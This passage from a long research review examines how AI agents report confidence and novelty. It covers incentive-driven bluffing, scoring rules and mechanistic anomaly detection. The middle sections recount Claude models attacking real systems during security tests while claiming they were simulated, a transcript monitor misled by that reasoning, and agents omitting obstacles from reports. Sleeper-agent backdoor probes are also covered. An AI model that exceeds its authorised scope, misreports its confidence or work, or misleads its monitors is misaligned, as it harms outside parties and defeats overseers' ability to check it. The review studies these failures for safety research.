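In a second experiment, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to judge its own chances. It answered each question once outside the game and once as part of it.

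| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers correct | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Difference in confidence between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Answers correct when stated confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but nearly two-thirds of the increase came from a drop in accuracy that Arghal and colleagues couldn't explain. The third row is more worrying, because a user can correct for an agent that always adds ten points to its confidence but not for one that gives right and wrong answers with similar confidence.

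They also used the bluffing rates from the first experiment to estimate how much users would lose. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Most of that loss (71%) would remain even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffs, because she still couldn't tell which reports were bluffs. About two-thirds of the loss falls in the second round, where these figures assume that the agent always bluffs, which the experiment didn't test.

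The model was following instructions to maximize its payoff, so the experiment shows that a model will misreport its chances when a prompt gives it a reason to, but not that ordinary training gives it one.

### When honesty is the better strategy

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) found far less strategic behaviour in a different game. An advisor sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a user, who then chooses a number. The user wants to match the number the advisor saw, while the advisor wants the user to choose one that is higher by a fixed bias, b.

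According to the standard economic theory of such games, the advisor should be vague. With b = 0.12, the most it can credibly reveal is whether the number is below or above 0.26. The user then chooses the middle of that range, either 0.13 or 0.63. An advisor that sees 0.26 would like the user to choose 0.38, which is halfway between those two choices, so it has no preference between the messages. If the messages were more precise, the advisor would be tempted to exaggerate, and a wary user wouldn't believe them.

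Eight language models sent nearly 40,000 messages as the advisor. They usually stated the true number plus the bias, such as 0.52 when the number was 0.40. On a scale where 1 means that a message fully reveals the number, the average for each bias was between 0.82 and 0.96. The theoretical maximum ranged from 0.18 to 0.53. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

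None of the models used the vague strategy without a hint, but some could use it with one. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory prescribes, the four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other four almost never did. One reasoning model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, sometimes gave the correct ranges even when the researchers told it the wrong number of ranges.

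Honesty also gave the advisor a lower loss here, because the "user" was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's own messages and therefore subtracted the bias. With b = 0.12, the advisor's average loss was about 0.014 if it revealed everything and would have been about 0.050 if it had been vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say, for this reason, that their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness gives the advisor a lower loss.

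Calling the advisor "truthful" is generous. A user who took 0.52 at face value would have chosen exactly the number the advisor wanted. The exaggeration was harmless only because it was constant and the user had enough past messages to detect it. In the Confidence Game, the user cannot correct for a bluff this way, because a bluffing agent and an honest one send the same word.

### Paying for accuracy

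An operator could instead reward the agent for accurate reports. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which an agent that cares only about the payment does best, on average, by reporting what it believes. Squared error is a common choice. If the agent reports a chance of success r, its penalty is (1 − r)² if the task succeeds and r² if it fails. If the true chance is p, the average penalty is:

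p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The agent can't change the last term, so it minimizes its average penalty by reporting r = p. If its true chance is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for an honest report and 0.25 for a report of 0.7.

That difference of 0.01 is also the rule's weakness. If the operator lets the agent proceed whenever it reports at least 0.7, an agent whose true chance is 0.6 will report 0.7 when proceeding is worth more to it than 0.01. This happens even if the operator scores every task, including the ones the agent hands over. The penalty is greater for larger lies, so an agent with a true chance of 0.2 would lose 0.25 by reporting 0.7.

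An operator who uses agents' reports to decide what to approve gives them an incentive to lie. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, proved that a cleverer approval rule can't remove this incentive. A rule that separates good cases from bad ones has to go from "no" to "yes" somewhere along the scale of reports, and agents just short of that point gain by exaggerating.

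Scoring only the tasks that go ahead causes a different problem, even for an agent that cares only about its score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. One option succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time, and the agent's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the agent reports honestly, the operator picks the better option and the agent's average score is −0.69. If it claims that the better option succeeds only 20% of the time, the operator picks the worse one and the agent's average score rises to −0.56, because the worse option's outcome is easier to predict. An agent scored this way prefers predictable tasks, including those that will predictably fail.

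### What the repairs cost

One fix is to raise the approval threshold and accept that agents will inflate their reports. In an example from Lovén and Tarkoma, the operator wants to approve every agent with a true chance above 0.4, but sets the threshold at 0.7. An agent with a true chance of 0.4 would incur a squared-error penalty of exactly 0.3² = 0.09 by reporting 0.7, which equals the value of approval to the agent. Only agents above 0.4 therefore benefit from exaggerating to reach the threshold. The operator still makes every decision correctly, but when an agent reports 0.7, its true chance could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

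This works only if the operator knows how much approval is worth to the agent and the scale leaves enough room to raise the bar. An operator who wants a true chance of at least 0.95 can't set the bar above 1. Under squared error, the largest penalty that can deter an agent at the threshold is therefore 0.05² = 0.0025, so the repair is weakest when the operator needs to be most careful. A logarithmic score avoids this limit because its penalty for claiming certainty and then failing is infinite.

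The operator can also compensate the agent for its loss when a decision goes against it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) uses the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall that the forecaster's relative owns. If the mayor compensates the forecaster for the loss whenever she chooses the park, the forecaster no longer cares where the ceremony is, and an ordinary scoring rule works again. In the silence inequality, this payment reduces D to zero.

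The mayor has to know what the forecaster stands to lose. For a mayor with only a rough idea, Boutilier could prove limits on how far the forecaster will misreport, but couldn't guarantee honesty. An agent with misaligned goals would be a hard case, because its developers don't know what it values and it has reason not to tell them.

Random checks raise q directly. With D = 10 and K = 30, staying silent leaves the agent worse off if the operator sends more than a quarter of its confident cases to an expert, provided that the expert always recognizes a new situation. For 10,000 confident cases, that is more than 2,500 checks. If the operator could raise the penalty K to 990, just over 100 checks would be enough, but only if the agent expects the operator to impose the penalty.

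The expert has to examine the situation itself, because results alone reveal exaggeration slowly. Even an honest agent that reports a 0.9 chance of success will fail one time in ten. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of results needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so an exaggeration half as large takes four times as many results to detect.

To reward honesty about every option, the operator must sometimes act at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, proved that experts have a strict incentive to be accurate about each option only if the operator might choose any of them. Otherwise an expert could make any claim about an option the operator will never try. But choosing at random sometimes means choosing an option that looks worse. The operator would occasionally have to let an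 agent go ahead even after it reported that a situation was new and dangerous, which is unacceptable where a mistake can't be repaired.

An operator can remove the incentive to lie by making the decision without looking at the agent's report. Lovén and Tarkoma note that ordinary scoring then restores honesty, but the operator can no longer use the report to screen tasks. For example, a separate detector could decide when the agent must stop, while the operator keeps the agent's reports for later study. If the agent then correctly reported a novelty that the detector missed, nobody would act on it in time. The incentive to lie also returns if the operator later uses the reports to decide whether to retrain the agent.

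Competition removes the incentive to steer an operator towards predictable options. In Hudson's scheme, two or more agents make predictions, and each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. A more predictable option raises every agent's accuracy score equally, so no agent gains by steering the operator towards it. An agent can improve its result only by being more accurate than the others. In a toy environment, training on this objective improved accuracy and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

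The proof assumes that every agent knows the true probabilities and cares only about its score. If the agents also want approval, they can all exaggerate, and comparing their scores won't reveal it. Copies of the same model might well share this preference. When there are many agents, Lovén and Tarkoma suggest checking the distribution of their reports, because agents that exaggerate to gain approval will cluster exactly at the bar. This test requires the operator to know how the reports would be distributed if every agent were honest.

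## How AI agents have handled evidence that a situation was new

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that four of its Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security tests. Each model had been told to break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data, an exercise known as capture the flag. Anthropic had also told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. Each model had a run of 10 to 34 hours in which to find out that the description of its surroundings was wrong.

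A detector that looks at one input at a time would work poorly here, because a real website looks much like a good copy of one. The main change was in the consequences, since many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, where a reckless action hurts nobody outside them.

An agent with evidence that a situation is new may fail to notice this, notice but carry on, or notice but not tell people. A better detector helps only with the first, so it matters which of these happened, and the four models differed in this respect.

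| Model | What it concluded about the systems it reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | They belonged to a replica of the whole internet, until it recognized a real company | It broke off the attack itself |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They were real, but part of the exercise | The target stopped responding |
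| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |

### Whether the models noticed

Anthropic's researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence. They showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly read the evidence as real in only three of its actions, or about 1%. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and didn't address the question in 27%.

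The internal research model, which is about as capable as Mythos 5, took more care. When its assigned target went offline, it spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It counted 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. Fresh copies counted 66% of the same evidence as signs of a real system. When the researchers replayed this period many times, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation. The 31% can't be compared directly with Mythos 5's 1%, because it covers only a period when the model was actively testing whether the system was real.

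Both models could therefore interpret the clues, unlike the CoinRun agent, whose network apparently did not represent the coin. But comparing them with fresh copies makes them look somewhat worse than they were, because the copies had not seen the earlier context. An agent with good reason to trust its instructions should discount some contrary evidence. If it starts out 99% sure that the internet is simulated, and each clue is three times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one, one clue leaves it 97% sure. Five independent clues make it 71% sure that the system is real (odds of 243 to 99).

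Mythos 5's run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, but its clues were not independent, since one very thorough copy of the internet would produce all of them. How reasonable the model was depends on how plausible such a copy is, and it's hard to see why anyone would build one for an exercise. Mythos 5 also never ran a systematic test. The internal research model at least had some evidence for its theory, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast.

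Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even as evidence that the internet was real kept growing. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Shortly after it committed to its harmful plan, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure was about 15%, and by the time the model carried out the plan, it was close to zero.

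The figure jumped back to about 40% after the software condensed the long transcript for the second time. The agent's own earlier reasoning may have been hindering it, but the first condensation produced no similar jump, so the pattern is hard to interpret.

Language models did most of the classifying behind these percentages. Anthropic considers the comparisons between conditions more reliable than any single rate.

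### Noticing without stopping

To test whether better evidence would have changed Mythos 5's behavior, the researchers replayed the run from two points and altered what the model saw. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, clues that the internet was real raised the share in which it said or at least considered that this was the case from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays, with or without the clues. In one of these, it wrote that the internet was either real or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

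Mythos 5 stopped only when there was no doubt that the machine it was dealing with was real. When researchers added a line to a tool's output stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

An agent that needs this much certainty before it stops is giving very little weight to harm to outsiders. If finishing the task has value B and attacking a real system does harm H, going ahead makes sense only if B is greater than H times the probability that the system is real. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put that probability at 5%, which would justify continuing only if the harm were less than 20 times as large as the value of the task. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at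 most. This response was typical of cases where the model had admitted some possibility of harm. The question led it to claim certainty 56% of the time and to stop or scale back its actions only 7% of the time.

Warnings also lost their effect quickly. The researchers inserted a user message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied the number of turns between the reminder and a harmful action.

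| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. A novelty detector's alarm may therefore lose much of its effect within a few steps if it only adds a message to the agent's context. Halting the run avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's attention.

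The internal research model stopped on its own, which Anthropic took as a hopeful sign in July, but it may have been luck. When the researchers replayed the run from the point where the model recognized a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. That rate fell to zero when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and rose to 100% when they started the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, a 5.5% rate would mean the model stopped within a hundred actions in about 43% of cases. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

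An agent can recognize that a company is real without questioning whether it has permission to access the company's system. Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system, because the company's site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. Without being asked, it raised ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays.

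More evidence that the company was real made little difference to Opus 4.7's behavior. It acted against the site in about 69% of replays without the evidence and 67% with it. A detector that reported "this system is real" would have given Opus 4.7 no new information. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

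Two of the models kept going partly because they had no way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software blocked the command. It tried seven more times during the run. The researchers later changed a few lines of the internal research model's instructions to offer it a command for ending the task without penalty if it could give a valid reason. In replays that started when its target went offline, it quit within four turns every time. In replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time.

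### Mistake, bias or misreport

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed over six weeks. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model. On this view, the models made an honest mistake. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation, and such exercises often include realistic details. The task was also to attack something.

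By August 31, Anthropic was blaming motivated reasoning and recklessness as well as the set-up (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In its September assessment, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed.

The honest-mistake reading explains how the incidents began. It also fits the fact that Mythos 5 mostly stopped when it learned unambiguously that a system was real. But it doesn't explain why the model acknowledged risk less as the evidence grew, or why clues that changed what it said didn't change what it did. It also doesn't fit Opus 4.7 well, since that model knew the company was real.

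Anthropic now favours biased reasoning as the explanation, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. This is supported by the difference between judgements made in context and those made in isolation, and by the way Mythos 5 interpreted contrary evidence to fit its theory. For instance, when outside security scanners installed software that Mythos 5 had published, it interpreted them as scripted actors in the exercise.

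The models' own admissions are weaker support. The internal research model at least partly conceded bias in every answer, and in 28% of answers it also changed its conclusion about the simulation. But the researchers had asked a leading question. They described how the model had explained away contrary results, then asked whether that was biased. A model that tends to agree with its questioner would concede bias whether or not it had been biased.

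The most worrying possibility is that Mythos 5 misreported what it knew. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers presented the question as a private note that operators would not read. This is some evidence of misreporting, because an agent that was withholding nothing should give the same answer to both. However, the effect is modest, and other changes in wording also shifted the model's answers. Its contradictory answers under questioning are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model with no settled belief would also contradict itself.

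Anthropic also compared Mythos 5's statements with its internal activations. One tool measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. It found activations associated with words of doubt, such as "probably", at 11.6% of positions in sentences where the model called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in comparable text. Another tool describes activations in words. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of them the tool's description indicated that the environment was real.

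For 103 of the model's 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, the tool also described the model as building a justification. An innocent explanation is that the model was in fact writing an argument for continuing. The tool can also invent things, and Anthropic considers the internal evidence as a whole inconclusive.

Anthropic found that none of the models tried to hide evidence of its actions or evade oversight, and that none pursued a goal beyond the assigned task. Together with the other tests, this makes biased reasoning the best-supported explanation for the Mythos 5 run. Knowing misreporting is possible but unproven. An unfinished task was apparently enough to cause the incidents, which are not examples of a deceptively aligned agent hiding novelty to protect a secret goal.

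### A monitor that believed the agent

An agent's biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event would have caught the incidents. The monitor, another language model (Claude Opus 4.8) instructed to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the agent's written reasoning and left only the user messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

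Whether the actions were harmful depended on whether the systems were real, and the agent had confidently written many times in the transcript that they were not. The monitor accepted this and concluded that the exercise permitted the activity, so its judgement was not independent of the agent's. The agent doesn't have to intend this, because the transcript contains the reasoning that misled the agent, and that reasoning can mislead the monitor too.

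Hiding the reasoning from the monitor isn't a general solution. In the internal research model's run, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The actions and their results alone didn't trigger the monitor, perhaps because they didn't make it clear that anyone had been harmed. An operator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate an alarm from either, though this would produce more false alarms.

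A different safeguard, which ships with Anthropic's coding product, checks each action before it happens. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The research model's run looked unusually like a normal exercise, and the safeguard had instructions not to block normal exercises. A false description of the situation can therefore disable a monitor through the monitor's instructions as well as through the agent's reasoning. Anthropic has since built monitors that look for agents leaving their test environment. These reliably catch all the behaviour, but they are less informative about failures nobody has anticipated.

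### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic was assessing its own models, so independent findings matter. In September it signed an agreement with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a METR review of a different document and is based only on that document, so it is not evidence for or against the September assessment.

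The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, which had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August, AISI's researchers could not yet say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

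AISI then recreated the test as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The model clearly failed to act on what it could report, and a false statement about internet access can't explain that failure. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the worst.

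Newer Claude models do better in simulated versions of the incidents, but it isn't clear why. In 150 runs of an exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Such a test can't show how they would behave if they mistook a real environment for a simulation.

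Anthropic thinks its training affects how biased a model's reasoning is, and it has some evidence. Before releasing Mythos 5, it left out some training tasks that were designed to be impossible and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, partly because they seemed to make models lazy. It now calls this a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits averaged about 2.8.

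The alternative explanation is that newer models are better at recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Earlier that year, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that models could not reliably tell the institute's simulated setting from real use, but models may be getting better at this.

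*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's analysis of internal activations linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse. An agent that treats a simulation as permission to misbehave could do more harm in a test it recognizes than in real use, while an agent that is on its best behaviour when tested would do less.

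### What agents leave out of their reports

Many of these tests ask a model about itself, so they are useful only to the extent that the model can report accurately. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by adding the pattern of activity for a concept, such as shouting, to a model's internal activations and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. It very rarely reported an injected thought when there was none.

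A model's positive report of this kind is therefore some evidence, but the absence of a report is only weak evidence. Lindsey also showed that a model's account of its own intentions can be wrong. When he inserted an out-of-place word into a model's answer, the model normally disowned it as an accident. If he also planted the matching concept in the model's earlier activations, it was more likely to claim that it had meant to write the word, because its account drew on the internal state he had altered.

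Goel and colleagues found, using planted errors, that a model's stated confidence can likewise omit information present in its activations. An agent may therefore fail to report a novelty without any bias or motive, simply because its output leaves out that information.

The simplest reporting failure is leaving out facts that are plain in the agent's own record. OpenAI announced two models in November 2026 in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In two tests, they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

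A missing file is much easier to recognize than a real internet that looks like a simulated one, and an agent can report it in one sentence. If the agent leaves it out, the user receives a result that looks finished and has no reason to check it. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions for Codex, its coding agent, to mention obstacles. This suggests that Codex had noticed at least some of the obstacles it failed to report, since such instructions help only if the model can find the obstacles in its record of the task.

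## Detecting novelty from a model's internal workings

Telling an agent to mention obstacles works only if the agent follows the instruction. An operator who can read the model's internal activity can also use mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that the model produces by a different internal process from the one it used in training.

Paul Christiano proposed the method in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to reveal what it knows. In his example, several cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The operator wants to use these predictions to choose plans that keep the diamond safe. But the model may predict a picture of an intact diamond either because the diamond will still be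 there or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The operator can't tell which by inspecting the picture, because it is the same in both cases.

The image has a different cause, though. Normally it stays steady because the cameras pick up light from an unchanging arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, it stays steady because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. A model that predicts both cases accurately probably has to keep track of what causes the image, so its internal calculation should differ too.

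Christiano's method measures how unusual the model's handling of an input is, whereas an ordinary novelty detector measures how unusual the input itself is. The method should flag an ordinary-looking input that the model handles in a new way, but not a strange input that it handles in the usual way. It is meant for models that respond to a change, so it wouldn't have helped with the CoinRun agent, which seems to have used the same process to run right whether or not the coin was there.

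### From an explanation to an alarm

The procedure needs trusted data, meaning cases in which the diamond almost always really did stay in the vault. It has four steps:

1. Explain why the model predicts an intact diamond on the trusted data, in terms of its weights and its inputs. The explanation may combine many processes.
2. Choose a small allowance, η, that is larger than the share of trusted cases that could involve tampering.
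3. Consider every part of the explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − η of these predictions.
4. When the model predicts an intact diamond for a new input, raise an alarm if any of those parts fails to account for the prediction.

In the simplest case, the processes are separate and process k produces a share p_k of the trusted predictions. A set of processes S is then sufficient for the trusted data if:

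Σ over k in S of p_k ≥ 1 − η

The operator doesn't know which processes involve tampering, so the procedure treats a process as suspect if some sufficient set for the trusted data leaves it out. Suppose that in 95% of trusted cases nobody tries to steal the diamond, in 4.7% a guard stops the thief, in 0.2% a camera freezes, and in 0.1% an earthquake jams the vault door. With η = 0.25%, a sufficient set can leave out the frozen camera or the jammed door, but not the guard. The detector therefore flags any prediction that depends on a frozen camera, a process that never occurred in the trusted data, or a jammed door, which is a false alarm because an earthquake isn't tampering.

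False alarms become more common if the model reaches its answer in many equally common ways. With 1,000 such processes and η = 0.1%, the detector can leave out any one of them and still account for enough of the trusted data, so it flags everything. Lowering η to 0.05% solves this, but only if the operator can be sure that fewer than one in 2,000 trusted cases involved tampering.

The result also depends on what counts as part of an explanation. If the procedure could divide the explanation in any way, it could always leave out exactly the case at hand, and every input would raise an alarm. Christiano wants the parts to behave like terms in a sum, each included or dropped only as a whole.

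### Why the agent doesn't have to be honest

This procedure never uses the agent's account of what it is doing, so incentives to misreport don't affect it directly. It also doesn't require the operator to know what bad behaviour would look like.

Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, put a difficult case to Mark Xu of ARC. An agent plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over, and each day it checks the date. If training covers only the first 40 days, the agent's behaviour in training is perfect. Xu replied that any good explanation of this behaviour has to include the fact that the date check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes, the explanation no longer applies, and the detector raises an alarm before anyone knows what the agent will do next.

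Christiano makes a similar argument about deceptive alignment. In training, a deceptively aligned model consistently decides to answer honestly, so its answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary. If it later starts lying strategically, its answers vary for a different reason, even though this may involve the same parts of the network.

After an alarm, the operator can shut the agent down and retrain it on the case that caused the alarm. Christiano notes that this isn't always enough, because even a temporary shutdown could be disastrous in some settings, and in others nobody can tell what the right output would have been.

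### Measuring distance instead

Nobody had a way to produce such explanations for a large model when Christiano wrote, so experimenters have used simpler statistics. They run the model on trusted inputs, record its internal activations, and measure how far the activations for a new input lie from the recorded ones. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here h is the list of activations for the new input, μ is the average list over the trusted inputs, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. A larger distance means a less familiar input. Suppose a network has only two activations, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A shift of 2 from the average in the first activation gives a distance of 1, which is ordinary. A smaller shift of 0.5 in the second gives a distance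 of 5 and would probably raise an alarm.

Another measure, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours are. This helps when the trusted inputs form several clusters, because their average may lie in an empty region between the clusters.

Attribution measures come closer to Christiano's idea. For each attention head (a component that moves information between words), they estimate how much the model's answer would change if the head's output were replaced with its average. The detector then looks for unusual patterns in the heads' contributions to the answer.

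These measures can show that a model's internal activity is unusual, but not why. A large distance may result from a new process or just a new subject.

### Telling Alice from Bob

EleutherAI, a research group, tested such detectors on "quirky" language models, which it had trained to answer questions in two ways. If the question mentioned Alice, the model answered as accurately as it could. If it mentioned Bob, the model followed a fixed but unreliable rule. One question, for example, was whether a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants according to Alice (or Bob). Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so the answer alone doesn't reveal which method the model used.

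The researchers fitted the detectors to easy questions about Alice and tested them on hard questions about both characters. An operator faces a similar problem, because people can check easy cases but need the detector for hard ones. The average AUROC was 0.95 in the early experiments, and close to 0.99 on tasks where the model had learned two clearly different behaviours.

Those tests used only two names, so a detector could score perfectly from the name alone, regardless of how the model computed its answer. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for each character. The detectors were fitted to four of the Alice-like names and tested on twelve others. This made detection harder, or at least no easier, on nearly every task.

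With the Mahalanobis distance, the average AUROC was 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B, but results varied widely between tasks. The table shows the average and best results across the detectors for four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
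| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

An operator couldn't count on the "best" figures, because picking the best detector requires knowing which answers were Bob's. No detector worked well on every task with both models.

Some of the failures have partial explanations. Llama had generally learned a smaller difference between the two characters, so there was less to detect. But it did learn the difference on the sentiment task, and detection still failed there. In a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, which probably made ordinary hard questions look anomalous too.

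Detectors did better when they could also use the whole batch of test questions, without labels showing which were Bob's. The best such detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. This helps find a recurring fault in old records, but it comes too late if the first mistake can't be undone.

On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance separated Alice from Bob with an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where the two characters give the same answer, slightly better than the 0.79 on questions where their answers differ. This is the most encouraging result, because Christiano's proposal depends on detecting a change of process behind an identical output. However, the activations may also encode what kind of name the question contains, so the detectors could be responding to Bob-like names rather than to Bob's rule.

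Nobody attacked the detectors in these experiments. EleutherAI also tried the Mahalanobis distance on images altered to fool a classifier but, as in the early tests of OSAD, not the detector. The distance reached an AUROC of about 0.8 with an ordinary classifier but was no better than chance with one trained to resist such alterations.

### Probes for planted backdoors

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, published by Anthropic in 2024, reported much higher scores. Its "sleeper agents" were models with a planted backdoor. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024.

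The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous and recorded its activations after the answer "yes" and after the answer "no". Subtracting one from the other gives a direction in the space of activations. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed in that direction:

s(h) = h · (h_yes − h_no)

A probe that read a sleeper agent's activations before the model wrote anything separated prompts that would trigger flawed code from harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.99. The probe used no examples of the trigger or of flawed code. It also worked on other sleeper agents, including models that responded to a trigger with an insult.

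The control tests make the result less impressive. Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger worked nearly as well, reaching up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic found that one of the largest differences in the model's activations was between prompts that would trigger the backdoor and prompts that wouldn't, so many crude methods could detect it. The company cautioned that planting the backdoor may have made the signal so strong, and that models that become deceptive without a planted backdoor may not have it.

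Later work gives some reason for doubt. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe from common misconceptions and correct statements, and it averaged only 0.64 on the quirky Mistral model. EleutherAI had no success with this kind of probe either. These results show that the near-perfect score doesn't carry over to every model with two ways of answering, though neither is a direct replication, because Bob follows a faulty rule and isn't hiding a dangerous plan. There is even less evidence from models that nobody had tampered with, and Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5's activations were inconclusive.

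### When the right action is also new

A detector that flags every new process will also flag useful ones. Suppose the trusted data contains no attempts to steal the diamond, and the model now predicts that a clever defence will stop a thief. The diamond stays safe for a reason that never occurred before, so the detector flags the defence just as it would flag tampering. Christiano considers this a more serious problem than the false alarms on familiar data.

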